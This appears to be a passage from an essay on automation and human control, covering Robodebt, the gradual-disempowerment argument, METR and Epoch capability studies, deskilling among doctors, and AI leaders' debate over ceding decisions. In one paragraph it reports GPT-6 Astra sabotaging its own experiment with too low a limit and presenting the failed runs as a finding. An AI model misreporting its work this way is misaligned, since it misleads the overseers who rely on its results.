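The old procedure had protected people partly because it was slow. The department had time for only 20,000 cases and picked the most suspicious ones, so most people with an innocent discrepancy never heard about it. Nobody had designed this as a safeguard, and it also meant the department failed to collect some real overpayments.

Once the human step was removed, an official's conscience protected fewer people, because officials who refuse to do something unlawful can stop it only if the work has to pass through them. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge his rulings in a higher court, so each one helped a single claimant without setting a precedent, and the letters kept going out. Holmes found that neither the tribunal nor the ombudsman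 had hindered the scheme.

Officials can also use their discretion cruelly. In the mid-twentieth-century American South, welfare workers used vague rules about "suitable homes" to refuse benefits to Black mothers. Those families would have fared better under software that paid everyone below a published income limit. The danger or benefit of removing officials depends on how much better or worse they treat people than the written rules require.

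### Gradual disempowerment

Removing one department's officers harmed the people who depended on that department. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, considers what would happen if institutions everywhere stopped needing people.

The argument starts with why economies and states serve people at all. People have some formal control through voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who can withdraw their work or consent have power over an institution even when it gives them no vote.

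East Germany's government depended on border guards to keep the Berlin Wall closed. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, faced a growing crowd and opened the gate without an order. A government with automated gates wouldn't have needed his cooperation to keep the crossing closed.

AI that can do people's work weakens this hold. If taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue, a general strike by half the workforce would cut that revenue by 30%. If AI companies come to supply most of the revenue and taxes on wages only 10%, the same strike would cut it by 5%, and the government could more easily wait it out. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have called a similar danger the "intelligence curse", by analogy with states that live on oil money and have less reason to invest in their citizens.

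Kulveit and his co-authors argue that competition will push institutions in this direction even if nobody wants the final result. A company that keeps people in slow or expensive jobs loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that protects those jobs fears falling behind rival countries. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws can make it easier to replace more workers. No AI has to rebel for this to happen, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it. By the time they object, they may have too little influence to reverse the changes.

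### What might keep people in place?

Many people already have political power without doing paid work. Pensioners in democracies produce little that a government can tax, yet governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. If the right to vote is enough, people could keep control of the state after AI takes over most jobs.

Kulveit's side can answer that elections need officials to count the votes honestly and soldiers to obey the winner, as well as a rule about who may vote. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. No large democracy has yet shown that voting rights last when almost nobody's work matters, so the example of pensioners is only partly reassuring.

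Law and liability also keep people, such as doctors, in jobs that AI might do. Medical Economics reports that rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI in real clinics without a doctor, and that the main American doctors' associations want AI to remain an aid to their members. A hospital that dismissed its doctors would still need licensed people to sign prescriptions and someone legally liable when treatment went wrong.

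Robodebt supports this reply, because a court case and a class action ended the scheme after years of complaints had failed. But the scheme ran for more than four years first. Legislators can also repeal a rule that requires a person's involvement, or keep requiring the person's signature while software makes the decision. Laws are therefore better at slowing the removal of people than at ensuring that those who stay have any influence.

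Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses themselves to want control over AI, since uncontrolled AI makes too many costly mistakes. This is a good reason to expect oversight where the owner pays for the mistakes. The Australian government initially didn't pay for its software's mistakes, because it billed the people they had harmed.

A more hopeful reply is that AI could give ordinary people some of their influence back. A benefit claimant with a capable assistant could have found the flaw in averaging and written an appeal in minutes. That would help if tribunals had time to hear the appeals and if the assistant served the claimant rather than the company that built it. But Kulveit's argument doesn't require AI to disobey its users. Even if a government's AI and a claimant's AI both obey their users, the government can afford far more AI.

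### How much work can AI take over?

These arguments matter sooner if AI can already do whole jobs by itself. Two studies from November 2026 seem to disagree about how close it is to doing so.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI progress for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the rate is 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, and AI usually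 completes tasks several times faster than a person would.

Epoch AI, a research group, instead gave models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%.

Both results can be right because they measure different things. METR's time-horizon tasks come with complete instructions, and most have answers a computer can check. The people who set the times were skilled but new to each project, so a 27-hour task is closer to what a freelancer could do in 27 hours than to what an experienced employee could. METR warns that most jobs involve other people and goals no program can score, and that models do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole.

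Epoch's tasks require more judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models. Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The code worked, so a supervisor who checked only whether it ran would have missed the wrong conclusion.

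METR found a similar gap when it tried tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. METR still rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

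The two studies also use different standards of success. METR's headline figure requires a model to succeed half the time, while Epoch hands over a task only when the work is good enough to use. If a report has ten parts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole report will be right only 35% of the time. Someone has to read all ten parts to find the bad ones. If the model improves to 99% on each part, the whole report will be right 90% of the time. An office may therefore see little change for years and then suddenly be able to do without a reviewer.

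Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. The best average score on the test rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, though this shows rapid progress only if the two rounds were equally hard.

Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap between tests and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate at OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times the figure for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google (about 9 minutes).

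These figures may understate AI's ability. If a quarter of the tasks that employees assign are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no AI can succeed 80% of the time. But an employer who hands a department's work over to AI will hand over the vague requests too.

AI can also speed up an organisation before it can replace anyone there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at a leading AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached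 this estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that AI can replace the researchers, because they could work twice as fast with an assistant whose every report still needed corrections.

### Could people take the work back?

An institution that regrets removing people can bring people back only if it can still find some who know the work. Robodebt was an early sign of this difficulty. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that inquiries from the public rose so much that the department had to hire short-term staff, who lacked the necessary expertise.

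In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem as an irony of automation. The better a machine works, the less practice its operators get. Yet they have to take over when it fails, which is often when the work is hardest. Mitchell and colleagues add that beginners who rely on an AI agent may never acquire the skill.

The best-known evidence from medicine comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. At the end of 2021 the centres began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn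 into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but critics doubt that AI caused it, since other things changed between the two periods the study compared. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI arrived to 1,382 afterward, counting those done with AI. Doctors may have missed more growths because they were busier or more tired.

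Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. If the only change had been that doctors lost some skill at working without AI, the rate with AI should have stayed at least close to 28.4%. The lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed, although doctors looking less carefully when they use AI could produce the same result.

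Three months is also a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise a growth. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the highlights were missing, as drivers may stop noticing street names after using satellite navigation. Attention should recover sooner than a lost skill, but the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to show whether it did. Medical Economics reports that the essay in JAMA treats loss of skill among endoscopists as documented, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. A convincing test would withdraw AI from a randomly chosen group of doctors and record whether, and how quickly, they return to their earlier rate.

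Organisations can prevent some of this loss if they set aside time for practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared autopilots were weakening their skills. A benefits office could similarly have its referees write one ruling in ten without AI. This would take time, so an office competing on speed or cutting its budget would be tempted to drop it, as Kulveit's argument implies.

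### Should people hand over decisions?

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to AI that is far more capable than they are. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published on 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Supporters can argue that if AI makes better decisions about emergency treatment, for example, requiring a human to decide will lead to more deaths.

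Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both said that people should keep the final say even when AI is more capable. Neither named Anthropic. Their companies compete with Anthropic, but that doesn't make their position wrong.

Anthropic answered that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei told critics that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

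Amodei's distinction is sensible for a single car, where the passenger chooses the destination and can get out, but it is harder to apply to a government office. Calculating one person's debt is a task, but software that does it 20,000 times a week, under a rule that no official reviews, is governing the people it assesses. Wang and Altman's principle also has a gap. Ministers and senior officials were in charge of Robodebt the whole time, but the people who received the letters had almost no say.
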